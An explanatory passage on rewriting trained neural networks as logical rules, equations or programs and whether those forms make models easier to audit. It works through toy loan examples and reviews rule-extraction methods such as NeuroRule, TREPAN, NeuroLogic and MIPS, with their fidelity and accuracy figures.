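# Writing learned models as logical rules or equations, and whether this makes them easier to audit

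## Logic, rules and equations as ways to write down a learned model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, so whatever the network has learned is stored in them. Nobody can read these numbers like a recipe or a contract. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) recounts that researchers have tried since the late 1980s to turn trained networks into logical rules, which are if-then statements built with "and", "or" and "not". Others look for closed-form equations, which are finite formulas made of standard operations such as addition, multiplication and sine.

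Much of this work is meant to support auditing, which means examining a model to predict its outputs, test a stated property, find the reasons for a decision or find a fault. Researchers often conflate three questions: whether a symbolic form of the model exists, whether the form someone has written down is faithful to the model, and whether anyone can use it for an audit. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. A perfectly faithful rule set with forty thousand conditions would not help a human reader. A readable rule with three conditions may still misdescribe the model in a fifth of cases.

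### What a network computes

The basic unit is the artificial neuron. It takes input numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

One common choice of f, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Another choice, a step function, gives 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

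*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), a study of rule extraction on medical data, uses a network that is tiny by modern standards, with layers of 32, 16 and 2 neurons. With twenty facts about a patient as input, it would have 1,234 weights and biases. A reader could follow any single calculation, since every step is school arithmetic, but could not say what a given weight is for. A weight in the second layer multiplies a quantity that already mixes all twenty facts, and its effect depends on which other neurons are at zero for that patient.

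Larger networks are harder to read. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, each neuron in an ordinary large network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs. To address this, OpenAI's researchers train networks in which most weights are zero. This makes small circuits readable, but the accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reports that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

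### A loan model as a sum, a rule and an equation

A made-up loan model shows what a successful translation looks like. The bank records three facts about each applicant, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no: high income (a), home ownership (b) and long employment (c). The model approves the loan if 2a + b + c is at least 2. This is a single neuron with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a step function.

| a (high income) | b (owns a home) | c (long employment) | 2a + b + c | Decision |
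|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | approve |

High income is enough by itself because it contributes 2. Without it, the sum reaches 2 only if b and c are both 1. So the model is equivalent to the rule "approve if a, or both b and c". The table proves this because it covers all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no facts. The rule belongs to propositional logic, which treats each statement as a whole that is either true or false and combines statements with "and", "or" and "not". The model can also be written as the equation y = a + bc − abc, where y is 1 if the bank approves the applicant and 0 otherwise.

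Weights of 2.3, 1.1 and 0.95 with the same threshold would give the same eight decisions, and so would infinitely many other sets of weights. Much of the rule's appeal is that it leaves out the differences between these sets, which don't affect any decision.

The example is easy because it has so few cases. Each further fact doubles the number, so 90 yes-or-no features, as in one hospital data set discussed below, allow more than 10²⁷ combinations. The example is also easier because its facts are already given as yes-or-no. Income is really a number, and a person or a program has to choose the cut-off that makes it "high". Kodavanti and colleagues let their search program choose such cut-offs, so a condition in one of their rules compares a measurement with a threshold or with another measurement.

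### Objects, relations and quantifiers

Suppose the bank now adds a policy: approve an applicant if some guarantor of the applicant has repaid past loans. No combination of a, b and c can express this, because it concerns a second person. First-order logic can:

for all x: if there exists a y such that guarantor(y, x) and repaid(y), then approve(x)

x and y are variables that can stand for any person in the bank's records. Guarantor, repaid and approve are predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of given objects. Repaid takes one object, while guarantor takes two, and their order matters. "For all" and "there exists" are quantifiers. "For all" means that a statement is true of every object, and "there exists" means that it is true of at least one.

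Propositional logic could imitate the policy for a fixed group of people by listing a case for each pair, such as "if Ana is Ben's guarantor and Ana has repaid, approve Ben." A bank with 1,000 customers would need 999,000 such statements, and 2,000 more when the next customer arrived. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) likewise distinguishes propositional systems, which evaluate specific statements, from first-order systems, whose variables can take on objects absent from the training data.

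More simply, the bank's staff could add a fourth column, d, for "has a guarantor who has repaid", and the whole policy would become propositional again: approve if a, or both b and c, or d. But a person would have to think of the column, and a database query would have to find the guarantors, before any learning began. *Symbolic Methodology in Numeric Data Mining*, which uses stock-market examples, makes the general point that a single-table learner cannot use other relations in a database unless somebody first adds the information from them to the table.

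Some systems do learn with a real second variable. Inductive logic programming, an older branch of machine learning, learns first-order rules directly from examples and background facts. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces neural networks whose explanations can contain "there exists". For example, Abe is Bart's grandparent if there exists some u such that Abe is a parent of u and u is a parent of Bart. The network scores every candidate for u and keeps the highest score, so one good candidate is enough. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that first-order learning has vastly more hypotheses to consider than propositional learning, and that first-order logic is much less common in modern machine learning than in deductive AI systems.

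### "First-order" rules with a single variable

Despite that rarity, many papers describe their rules as "first-order". Many of these rules have the form "for all x, if A(x) and B(x), then C(x)". The label is formally correct, since the rule has predicates, a variable and a quantifier, and *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, uses a rule of this form to illustrate first-order logic. With only one variable, though, the rule cannot relate an applicant to anybody else. Applying it to a person means checking A and B and concluding C, which the propositional rule "if A and B, then C" already does for each row of a table. Rewriting the toy rule as "for all x, if highIncome(x), or both ownsHome(x) and longEmployment(x), then approve(x)" would therefore add nothing. Giraud-Carrier and Martinez acknowledged this in the 1990s in *An Integrated Framework for Learning and Reasoning*, where they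 called their own one-variable clauses "essentially non-recursive, propositional".

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, say their method gives explanations in "the formalism of First-Order Logic". The network's inputs are concepts, meaning features with human-readable names and scores between 0 and 1. A penalty during training pushes the network to rely on few of them. After training, the method rounds the remaining concepts and the network's output to 0 or 1 and puts the results in a truth table like the one above, but without the combinations that don't appear in the data. Each row with output 1 becomes a string of concepts, or their negations, joined by "and". The first-order formula consists of these strings joined by "or", with "for all" in front.

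The procedure is propositional logic up to that last step, and the last step adds no relation between objects. One rule from a database of intensive-care patients says, in effect, that a patient recovers exactly when the flags for liver disease, stroke and malignancy are all absent. The paper's appendix omits variables and quantifiers from its rules "for simplicity", and the rules lose no meaning as a result. A 2023 paper on relational models by three of the same researchers makes the same point, describing the standard concept network as the special case in which every predicate takes one object. The label is harmless unless someone buys such a system expecting rules that relate one person to another, such as a borrower to a guarantor.

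### Rules that describe a model and rules that replace it

A bank that has both a network and a rule set can keep making decisions with the network and use the rules to describe it, or it can replace the network with the rules. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, offer their method for both purposes. They recommend replacing the network when a readable classifier matters most and some loss of accuracy is acceptable, and keeping it when performance matters most and approximate explanations are enough.

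If the rules make the decisions, an error in them leads to a bad loan decision, and the applicant can at least see the rule behind it. If the rules only describe the network, an error in them is a false statement about how the bank treats people. A simpler model that imitates another model's outputs is usually called a surrogate. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) repeats the standard worry about surrogates, that rules derived after training may not match the model's behaviour. Some networks avoid this problem because they are designed to translate exactly into a formula.

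### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the original model. Accuracy is the share on which a model's output matches the true answer. For a surrogate S, a model M and true answers y:

fidelity of S = share of inputs x with S(x) = M(x)

accuracy of S = share of inputs x with S(x) = y

Papers sometimes use one word for two different measures. Kodavanti and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the network when they define what their search maximises, but agreement with the true diagnoses when they report results.

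When there are only two possible outputs, a surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the network limit each other. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 applicants and a surrogate agrees with it on 90. Each of the ten disagreements turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong one into a right one, so the surrogate is right about between 70 and 90 applicants. Likewise, a gap in accuracy sets a minimum for how often the two disagree. On breast-cancer cases with extreme measurements, outside the range of the network's training data, the NeuroRule rules averaged 90.9% accuracy and the network 75.9%. The higher accuracy would help a clinic that wants to replace the network, but the rules must have misdescribed the network on at least 15% of those cases.

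The size of a rule set matters because a person has to read it. When the NeuroRule search rewarded only agreement with the network, its rule sets for one split of a diabetes data set averaged about 103 conditions. Adding a reward for brevity cut the average to about 6, and accuracy stayed at 72%.

The four experiments in the entropy-based paper show that a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on another. The rules' score in the table is an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, so it is only roughly comparable with the network's accuracy.

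| Task | Network accuracy | Rules' score against true answers | Fidelity | Average terms in a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery in intensive care | 79.05% | 66.93% | 79.11% | 3.5 |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.51% | 89.88% | 90.90% | 3.1 |
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 99.81% | 99.62% | 99.63% | 50.0 |
| Bird species | 92.95% | 95.24% | 99.86% | 3.7 |

The intensive-care rules are short enough to memorise, but they disagree with the network on about one patient in five. The digit rules match the network almost perfectly and run to fifty terms. They are this long because the formula for "even" includes, for each of the five even digits, the condition that the image shows that digit and none of the other nine.

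### Four things an auditor might want

With the toy loan rule, all four audit tasks are easy. An auditor can predict that an applicant who owns a home but has neither a high income nor long employment will be refused. If the bank wants to promise that buying a home will never cause a refusal, the auditor can confirm this for every case, because the rule contains no "not" and so changing a fact from no to yes cannot turn an approval into a refusal. The auditor can also find the reasons for the homeowner's refusal, since either a high income or long employment would have reversed it.

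Finding a fault in a model requires a standard from outside it. If the law forbids counting home ownership, the fault is the b in the rule, where a reader can see it. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose rule equates "wolf" with snow and trees, which suggests a bias in how the training pictures were collected.

Success at one task may not carry over to another. A surrogate with 99% fidelity predicts well, but a guarantee that something never happens can fail in the remaining 1% of cases. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) divides auditability differently, into six separately testable properties of agents that learn by trial and error. Liu found that the rule sets of independently trained agents overlapped substantially (0.56, where 1 means identical), but that in new situations the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, a rate Liu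 could not distinguish from chance. An auditor who compared only the rules would have expected the agents to behave alike.

### The case for symbolic form

Supporters of symbolic form argue that it is explicit. Ciravegna and colleagues write that a formula is rigorous and unambiguous, and that formulas for single cases combine into formulas for whole classes. *NEUROLOGIC*, a paper on extracting rules from deep networks, calls the insights from rule-based explanations "rigorous and globally interpretable", meaning that they cover the whole model rather than one decision at a time. But its abstract also says that existing methods mostly handle small, fully connected networks.

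Kodavanti and colleagues point out that domain experts can also edit a rule directly to remove a bias or add a constraint, which they cannot do with weights. In the toy model, deleting "or both b and c" stops home ownership from counting. This works only if the rules make the decisions. If the bank still uses the network and the rules only describe it, editing them doesn't change who gets a loan.

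Anyone can also check a formula by running it on test cases and measuring how often it is right. Standard algorithms can shorten a formula without changing its meaning. For example, "person and nose, or not person and nose" reduces to "nose". If the formula is small, a program can try every possible input, as with the eight rows for the loan model.

Published work gives the least argument for portability. Ciravegna and colleagues ask for a language of explanation "formal enough to be implementable in a machine", and the toy rule would fit in a spreadsheet cell or in one line of almost any programming language. But a network is also portable, because it consists only of multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. Kodavanti and colleagues apply the word "portable" to networks, which they call "portable knowledge repositories" from which others can extract rules after the training data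 are gone.

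## Extracting approximate rules from a trained network

Rule extraction produces rules that imitate a trained network. The rules are nearly always approximate, so it matters how closely they follow the network and on which inputs. Methods differ mainly in how much of the network they use. A 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues sorted them into three families, according to *ERIC*, a 2020 paper on image networks by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi.

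### Pedagogical, decompositional and mixed methods

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box. They run it on many inputs, record the outputs and fit rules to the pairs. For the toy loan model, this means running the network on all eight combinations of high income (a), home ownership (b) and long employment (c), then looking for a short rule that gives the same decisions.

Decompositional methods write separate rules for the network's internal parts, such as single neurons, so that the rules together describe the whole network. The loan model has one neuron, with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2. A program can work out from these numbers that a is enough by itself to reach the threshold, and that b and c are enough together. Mixed methods, which Andrews and colleagues called "eclectic", combine this approach with one that uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

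A pedagogical method works on any model that can be run, even without access to its weights. But its rules depend on which inputs it tries, and they describe only the model's inputs and outputs. A decompositional method needs the weights, and in a network with several layers it must chain each layer's rules to the next layer's. Most methods of either kind also turn continuous values into yes-or-no values. Townsend and colleagues attribute the familiar trade-off between readable rules and faithful ones to the information lost in this step.

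### KBANN and TREPAN

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extract rules from a network that was itself built from rules. First, an expert writes rough rules for a task, which need be "neither complete nor correct", as Towell and Shavlik put it in an earlier paper. A program called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks) then builds a network whose connections mirror those rules. Training on examples adjusts the weights, and an extraction program converts the trained network back into corrected rules. This decompositional method has an advantage because the neurons already had meanings before training.

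The extracted rules had the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold, then this neuron is on". A neuron with equal weights and a step function computes exactly this kind of M-of-N rule. When the weights are unequal, the rule only approximates the neuron. The rule "approve if at least two of a, b and c hold" agrees with the loan model in seven of the eight cases and fails for the applicant who has a high income but meets neither of the other conditions. Towell and Shavlik report that their rules closely matched the networks' accuracy and did better than rules from programs that refined the expert's rules directly.

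TREPAN is the best-known early pedagogical method. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) used it to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a decision, from examples labeled by the network. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples in the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and run the network on them. Craven and Shavlik found that the trees kept high fidelity to their networks while staying comprehensible.

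### How NeuroRule searches for rules

Kodavanti and colleagues developed NeuroRule, a recent pedagogical method. Its search program does not read the weights of the network, which is the small one from the previous section with layers of 32, 16 and 2 neurons.

Each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", followed by a class such as "disease" and a number called a coefficient. A condition compares one measurement with a threshold or with another measurement, and it may first multiply a measurement by a constant or raise it to a power. A made-up example is "if 2 × age > blood pressure and cholesterol > 240, then disease, 0.8". For each patient, every rule whose conditions hold adds its coefficient to the total for its class, and the class with the highest total becomes the prediction. If no rule applies, a default rule gives the most common class. A reader can't rely on one rule in isolation,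 because two rules with smaller coefficients may together outweigh it.

The search imitates evolution, keeping a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations. In each generation, it picks well-scoring rule sets as parents and combines them, for instance by joining the upper part of one to the lower part of another, or by merging rules that lead to the same class. It also makes random changes, called mutations, that can shift a threshold, add or drop a condition, reorder the rules or replace the default. It discards any mutation that creates a contradiction, such as "age below 20 and age above 30", or a redundancy, such as "age below 20 and age below 15".

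A rule set's score, or fitness, is its fidelity to the network and does not depend on the true diagnoses. A second version of the search also selects for rule sets with fewer conditions. It uses a standard algorithm, NSGA-II, which keeps the two aims separate and favours rule sets that no rival beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. This produces rule sets ranging from short ones that roughly approximate the network to longer ones that match it more closely. From each run, Kodavanti and colleagues took the rule set with the highest accuracy on ordinary cases.

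A third version is for cases where the training data are no longer available. The program needs to know the original range of each measurement. It draws random values from within those ranges, runs the network on these invented patients, and evolves rules from the network's outputs.

### NeuroRule on three clinical data sets

Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on breast-cancer diagnoses from images of cell samples, on a merged collection of heart-disease records and on a large American health survey with diabetes as the outcome. They trained the network only on patients in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution. They used the remaining patients, who have extreme measurements, to test how well each model extends beyond its training data. The table gives accuracy against the true diagnoses, averaged over ten runs, for rules that the program evolved for agreement alone.

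| Data set and training share | Network, ordinary cases | Rules, ordinary cases | Network, extreme cases | Rules, extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% |
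| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 85.7% |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% |

The network was more accurate than the rules in eight of the nine comparisons on ordinary cases, but the rules were more accurate in seven of the nine on extreme cases. The two exceptions were breast cancer and diabetes at the 95% split, where the network was trained on the widest range of patients. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules pick up general principles, while the network also fits the quirks of its training data. That may be right, but where the rules are more accurate than the network, some of their predictions must differ from the network's, so they misdescribe it.

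Rewarding brevity made the rules much shorter. For breast cancer at the 80% split, the average fell from about 39 conditions to 1.5, and for heart disease from about 132 to 7. The 1.5-condition rule sets, which a clinician could learn in a minute, were as accurate as the long rule sets on ordinary breast-cancer cases (94.7%) and slightly more accurate on extreme cases (92.5%).

### NeuroRule's missing fidelity scores

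The search calculates how well each candidate agrees with the network, but the paper doesn't report this fidelity score for the finished rules. It reports only accuracy on ordinary cases, accuracy on extreme cases and the number of conditions.

A reader can work out some of the missing fidelity figures. At the 80% split, the network made no errors on ordinary breast-cancer cases, so the rules' fidelity there equalled their accuracy, 94.7%. This figure was the same for the long and short rule sets, so the long set's roughly 37 extra conditions did not improve fidelity on these patients. For the extreme cases, fidelity was between 67% and 85%, depending on how often the network and the rules made mistakes on the same patients.

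For diabetes, the network was right about 74.9% of ordinary cases and the rules about 72.0%, so fidelity could be anywhere from 47% to 97%. The low end is implausible because the search rewarded agreement with the network, but the published figures don't rule it out.

As a baseline, the same paper tests EVOTER, the older system NeuroRule builds on, which evolves the same kind of rules directly from the true diagnoses without using the network. On ordinary heart-disease cases at the 80% split, EVOTER was 89.8% accurate and NeuroRule 90.0%. NeuroRule did better in most comparisons, usually by a point or two, which Kodavanti and colleagues plausibly attribute to the network smoothing out noise in the data. But rules evolved without the network were almost as accurate, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a rule set describes the network.

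With the rules from invented patients, accuracy on ordinary heart-disease cases at the 80% split fell from 90.0% to 83.5%, and on ordinary breast-cancer cases from 94.7% to 92.7%. Kodavanti and colleagues think the search was partly matching the network in regions where the network had no training data and behaved erratically. An auditor might want rules that reproduce this erratic behaviour if such inputs can occur in practice. Here too, a fidelity score on the invented patients would have shown whether the rules had captured it.

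### Rules for single neurons in deep networks

A pedagogical method produces readable rules only if conditions on individual inputs make sense to a person, as "cholesterol above 240" does and "pixel 4,071 brighter than 0.6" does not. For images and text, researchers have therefore written rules whose conditions refer to neurons inside the network.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, applied M-of-N rules to one layer at a time. For a given neuron, their program turns each input into a yes-or-no condition, orders the conditions by the size of their weights, and tries every M-of-N rule on the first N conditions. It keeps the rule with the lowest value of

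error + β × complexity

Error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. Complexity grows with the rule's length when written out with "and" and "or", and β sets how heavily length is penalized. One neuron in the first hidden layer of a clothing classifier shows the trade-off. A 5-of-13 rule disagreed with it on 0.025% of inputs, a 3-of-4 rule on 0.043%, and a single condition on 0.13%. Written out in full, the 5-of-13 rule has 1,287 alternatives of five conditions each, and the 3-of-4 rule has four alternatives of three conditions each.

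That neuron was an easy case. In the inner layers, the program often found no rule that was both short and accurate, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that it "may be impossible" to use rule extraction as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic. The final layer was much easier to describe, and rules that used as few as 3 of its 128 input neurons often matched it more than 99% of the time.

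ERIC concentrates on the late layers too. Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, to distinguish three kinds of road scene at a time, chosen from five. They counted a kernel, a filter that responds to a particular visual pattern, as "on" for an image if its output exceeded its average over the training images. A tree learner then found rules that predict the network's answer from the last layer of 512 kernels. People named each kernel by looking at the ten images that activated it most.

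One resulting rule was "crowd and no grass, therefore street", which is false in general but reasonable for a network trained only on images of streets, forests and deserts. The programs had between 25 and 36 rules. On test images, they were 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points less accurate than the network, depending on which three scenes were used. In a few cases the rules made the same mistake as the network and suggested why. For example, both mistook a forest road for a desert road, and the rule that produced the error was "grass and no trees, therefore desert". When Townsend and colleagues extended the rules back through several layers, accuracy dropped and the programs grew rapidly.

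### NeuroLogic and hidden predicates

*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) avoids chaining layers altogether. The user picks one layer, and the method looks in it for neurons that are good at picking out a class. For each neuron and each class, the program searches for the activation threshold t with the highest purity:

purity(t) = share of the class with activation at or above t + share of all other inputs with activation below t

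A neuron that reaches its threshold for 90% of sad tweets and 20% of other tweets has a purity of 0.9 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.7. A perfect detector has a purity of 2, and an irrelevant neuron has a purity of about 1. The program keeps the few neurons with the highest purity for each class and treats "this neuron is at or above its threshold" as a predicate of the input, which the paper calls a hidden predicate.

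Next, the program runs the training examples of a class through the network and records which predicates are true for each. Suppose there are four predicates and the examples produce only three distinct patterns: all four true, all but the fourth true, and all but the third true. The rule for the class is then these three patterns joined by "or". Such a rule lists everything that occurred, relevant or not, so a decision-tree learner prunes it. The last step links each predicate to something people can read. For tables of numbers, this is another decision tree, fitted to separate the inputs that make the predicate true from those that make it false. The method therefore explains the neurons it selects by how they respond to inputs, not by how the network computes them.

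The paper reports fidelity, which Kodavanti and colleagues do not. It compares NeuroLogic with three rival methods, the decision-tree learner C5.0 and the extraction systems ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, on four small data sets: an artificial logic puzzle, two breast-cancer tasks and a physics task. For each method and data set, it gives fidelity and the average number of clauses, which are strings of conditions joined by "and".

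| Data set | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle (XOR) | 53.0%, 1 clause | 91.4%, 87 clauses | 92.4%, 3.6 clauses | 90.3%, 10.8 clauses |
| Hormone-receptor status | 89.3%, 22 clauses | 94.7%, 48 clauses | 94.7%, 5.9 clauses | 92.7%, 5.8 clauses |
| Tumour type | 89.3%, 13 clauses | 89.4%, 30 clauses | 89.1%, 5.2 clauses | 92.0%, 3.6 clauses |
| Gamma rays or background | 85.4%, 58 clauses | 87.4%, 392 clauses | 91.5%, 7.4 clauses | 90.8%, 6.0 clauses |

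NeuroLogic had the highest fidelity on only one of the four tasks, but it is faster than ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN and produces shorter clauses. On the tumour task, it took 2.3 seconds and averaged 2.7 conditions per clause, while CGXPLAIN took 285 seconds and averaged 27.8 conditions.

On the tumour data, NeuroLogic's accuracy was 90.7%, slightly below the 91.3% it would get by always predicting the common type, because only 8.7% of patients have the rarer one. In the logic puzzle, the true answer depends only on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1, which takes two clauses of two conditions each. NeuroLogic used about eleven clauses averaging nearly seven conditions each, and still disagreed with the network in about one case in ten.

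One test used a version of DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules built from predicates in the last of the model's six layers classified 80.58% of tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. This rule set had 114 clauses, with an average of four to six conditions each. Rules built from first-layer predicates classified only 38.92% correctly.

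This is a real achievement of scale, but the rules capture less of the model than a reader might infer from the numbers. They replace only the final step, from the last layer's neurons to an emotion, so all six layers must still run to determine whether a predicate is true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also found extraction easy at this step. For this test the paper reports accuracy but not fidelity, and two classifiers with these scores could disagree on up to 39% of the tweets. Interpreting the predicates is a separate problem, which the paper addresses by masking words and checking which predicates change.

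### From recurrent networks to Python programs

The rules described so far apply to a whole input at once. A recurrent network instead reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A faithful description of the network must include how this state changes, so a program with a loop is a natural form for the extracted rules.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the translation into Python. Their system, MIPS, works in four steps:

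1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task with perfect test accuracy.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.
3. It collects the hidden states from many runs and checks whether they fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. If so, it replaces them with bits or whole numbers. The states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are all 1.5 times a whole number plus 0.2, so the program can store them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
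4. It writes the network's behaviour as a table from old state and input to new state, and looks for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

When the network added two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. The resulting program uses one bit for the current digit of the sum and the other for the carry, which it sets to 1 if at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. Children learn this method for adding in columns, and no hint of it was supplied beforehand.

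MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list or tracking whether the count of ones so far is odd. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded the tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. The networks were very small, with hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers, and every task that MIPS solved needed seven or fewer. Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries into the table, so the search for a formula failed. Others occurred because the network stored information in continuous quantities, as in the task of finding the most frequent number.

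Where MIPS succeeds, the program reproduces the network's answers on all the test data, which is a much stronger result than 90% fidelity. Such a program can even be proved correct, as Michaud and colleagues did for addition using a verification tool. But correct programs are not always readable. The one for "and", which should output 1 when both input bits are 1, uses six alternatives of four conditions each plus a second state variable, so a reader who didn't know its purpose would need some time to work it out.

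Another limit for audits is that MIPS picks the smallest network for each task, whereas an auditor has to examine the network a company uses.

### Rules for attention features in GPT-2

Most modern language models are transformers, which relate the words of a text to each other through components called attention heads. At each word, a head gives every earlier word a weight and passes on a weighted mix of information from those words. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules for these heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 124 million parameters.

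The researchers tried to write rules for features rather than for the model's output. Features are recurring patterns in an attention head's activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to separate. The researchers trained one autoencoder with 2,048 features for each head, then tried to identify which earlier word and which current word would switch each feature on.

The program computes two scores from the weights. The attention score measures how strongly the current word draws on a given earlier word, and the value score measures how much that earlier word pushes the feature up or down. When both scores are high, the pair of words gives a skip-gram rule, such as "if the text contains 'If' and the current word is 'then', the feature is on". The autoencoder for a head's input has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. The program uses the weights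 to narrow these to 10,000 candidates, then ranks the candidates by their measured effect on a small set of texts. The approach is therefore largely decompositional, though it also uses some data.

Friedman and colleagues report that a majority of the features could be described well with around 100 skip-gram rules each. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules matched them less closely. At 100 rules per feature, describing all of one head's features would take about 200,000 rules. Those rules would still leave out the feed-forward layers, which do much of a transformer's processing between rounds of attention.

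Some features also depend on the absence of certain words. One feature in the first layer normally switches on at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". If the word "twitter" is also present, it draws the head's attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and found signs of such rules for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. To check that the effect was causal, they inserted one to four copies of a suppressing word into texts that would otherwise switch a feature on, and the feature's activity fell further with each copy. They also found a few counting rules, including a feature that grows stronger as the word "games" recurs.

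People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Absence rules are hard to discover this way because the suppressing word doesn't appear in those texts. The paper acknowledges a similar weakness in its evaluation of the skip-gram rules, which used the texts that activated a feature most strongly, plus random texts that didn't activate it. Random texts seldom contain near misses, such as Twitter addresses, so the rule "'://' followed by 'com'" could score very well while being wrong about every link to Twitter.

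## Models that are logic from the start, or translate into it exactly

The methods described so far start from a trained network and produce rules that may not match it exactly. Learning rules directly avoids this problem because there is no separate network to approximate. A designer can also restrict a network so that its weights can be read as a formula. For several families of networks, researchers have proved that an exact formula always exists, although it is often too complicated for anyone to read.

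### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming, a field that Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, learns first-order rules from background facts B, positive examples and negative examples. The learner looks for a set of rules H, called a logic program, that meets two conditions:

- B and H together entail every positive example.
- B and H together entail no negative example.

B and H entail a statement if it has to be true whenever everything in B and H is true.

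Suppose a program has to learn what "grandmother" means. In the background knowledge B, Ann and Gus are Bob's parents, Ann is also Eve's parent, Bob is Cat's parent, and Eve is Fay's parent. Ann, Eve, Cat and Fay are female. The positive examples are that Ann is the grandmother of Cat and of Fay. The negative examples pair Gus with Cat, Ann with Bob, and Eve with Fay. A simple learner starts with a very general rule and adds conditions until the rule excludes every negative example.

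| Conditions for "x is a grandmother of y" | Positive examples covered | Negative examples wrongly covered |
|---|---|---|
| x is a parent of some z | both | all three |
| x is a parent of some z, and z is a parent of y | both | Gus with Cat |
| x is a parent of some z, z is a parent of y, and x is female | both | none |

The result is a genuine first-order rule, because z links two people:

for all x and y: if there exists a z such that parent(x, z) and parent(z, y) and female(x), then grandmother(x, y)

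The rule "x is a parent of two different people, and one of them is a parent of y" also fits these examples, because B gives Ann two children and Gus only one. Adding a grandfather with two children to the negative examples would exclude it. A program that lists the two positive examples would also satisfy the definition, so learners usually prefer short programs with variables.

Rules can also refer to themselves. Two rules are enough to define "ancestor" for families of any depth: a parent is an ancestor, and a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor.

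Searching for a rule is difficult because the number of candidates grows quickly. With the predicates parent and female and three variables, there are 12 possible conditions and 4,096 ways to combine them with "and". Ten two-place predicates and five variables give 250 possible conditions and about 10⁷⁵ combinations. The strict definition also fails if a single example is mislabelled. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2018) addressed this by giving candidate rules adjustable weights and training them like the weights of a neural network.

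The advantage for an auditor is that H is the model, so there is no need to measure how faithfully it represents the model. Researchers have separately tested whether people can use such a program after reading it. The facts must be in symbolic form before learning starts, so this approach doesn't help when the input is a photograph.

### TELL and non-negative weights

Neural networks can learn from photographs, so some researchers build networks whose last part can be read as logic. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) introduces a layer called TELL, whose weights cannot be negative. Each neuron's output counts as true if its weighted sum plus the bias is above zero.

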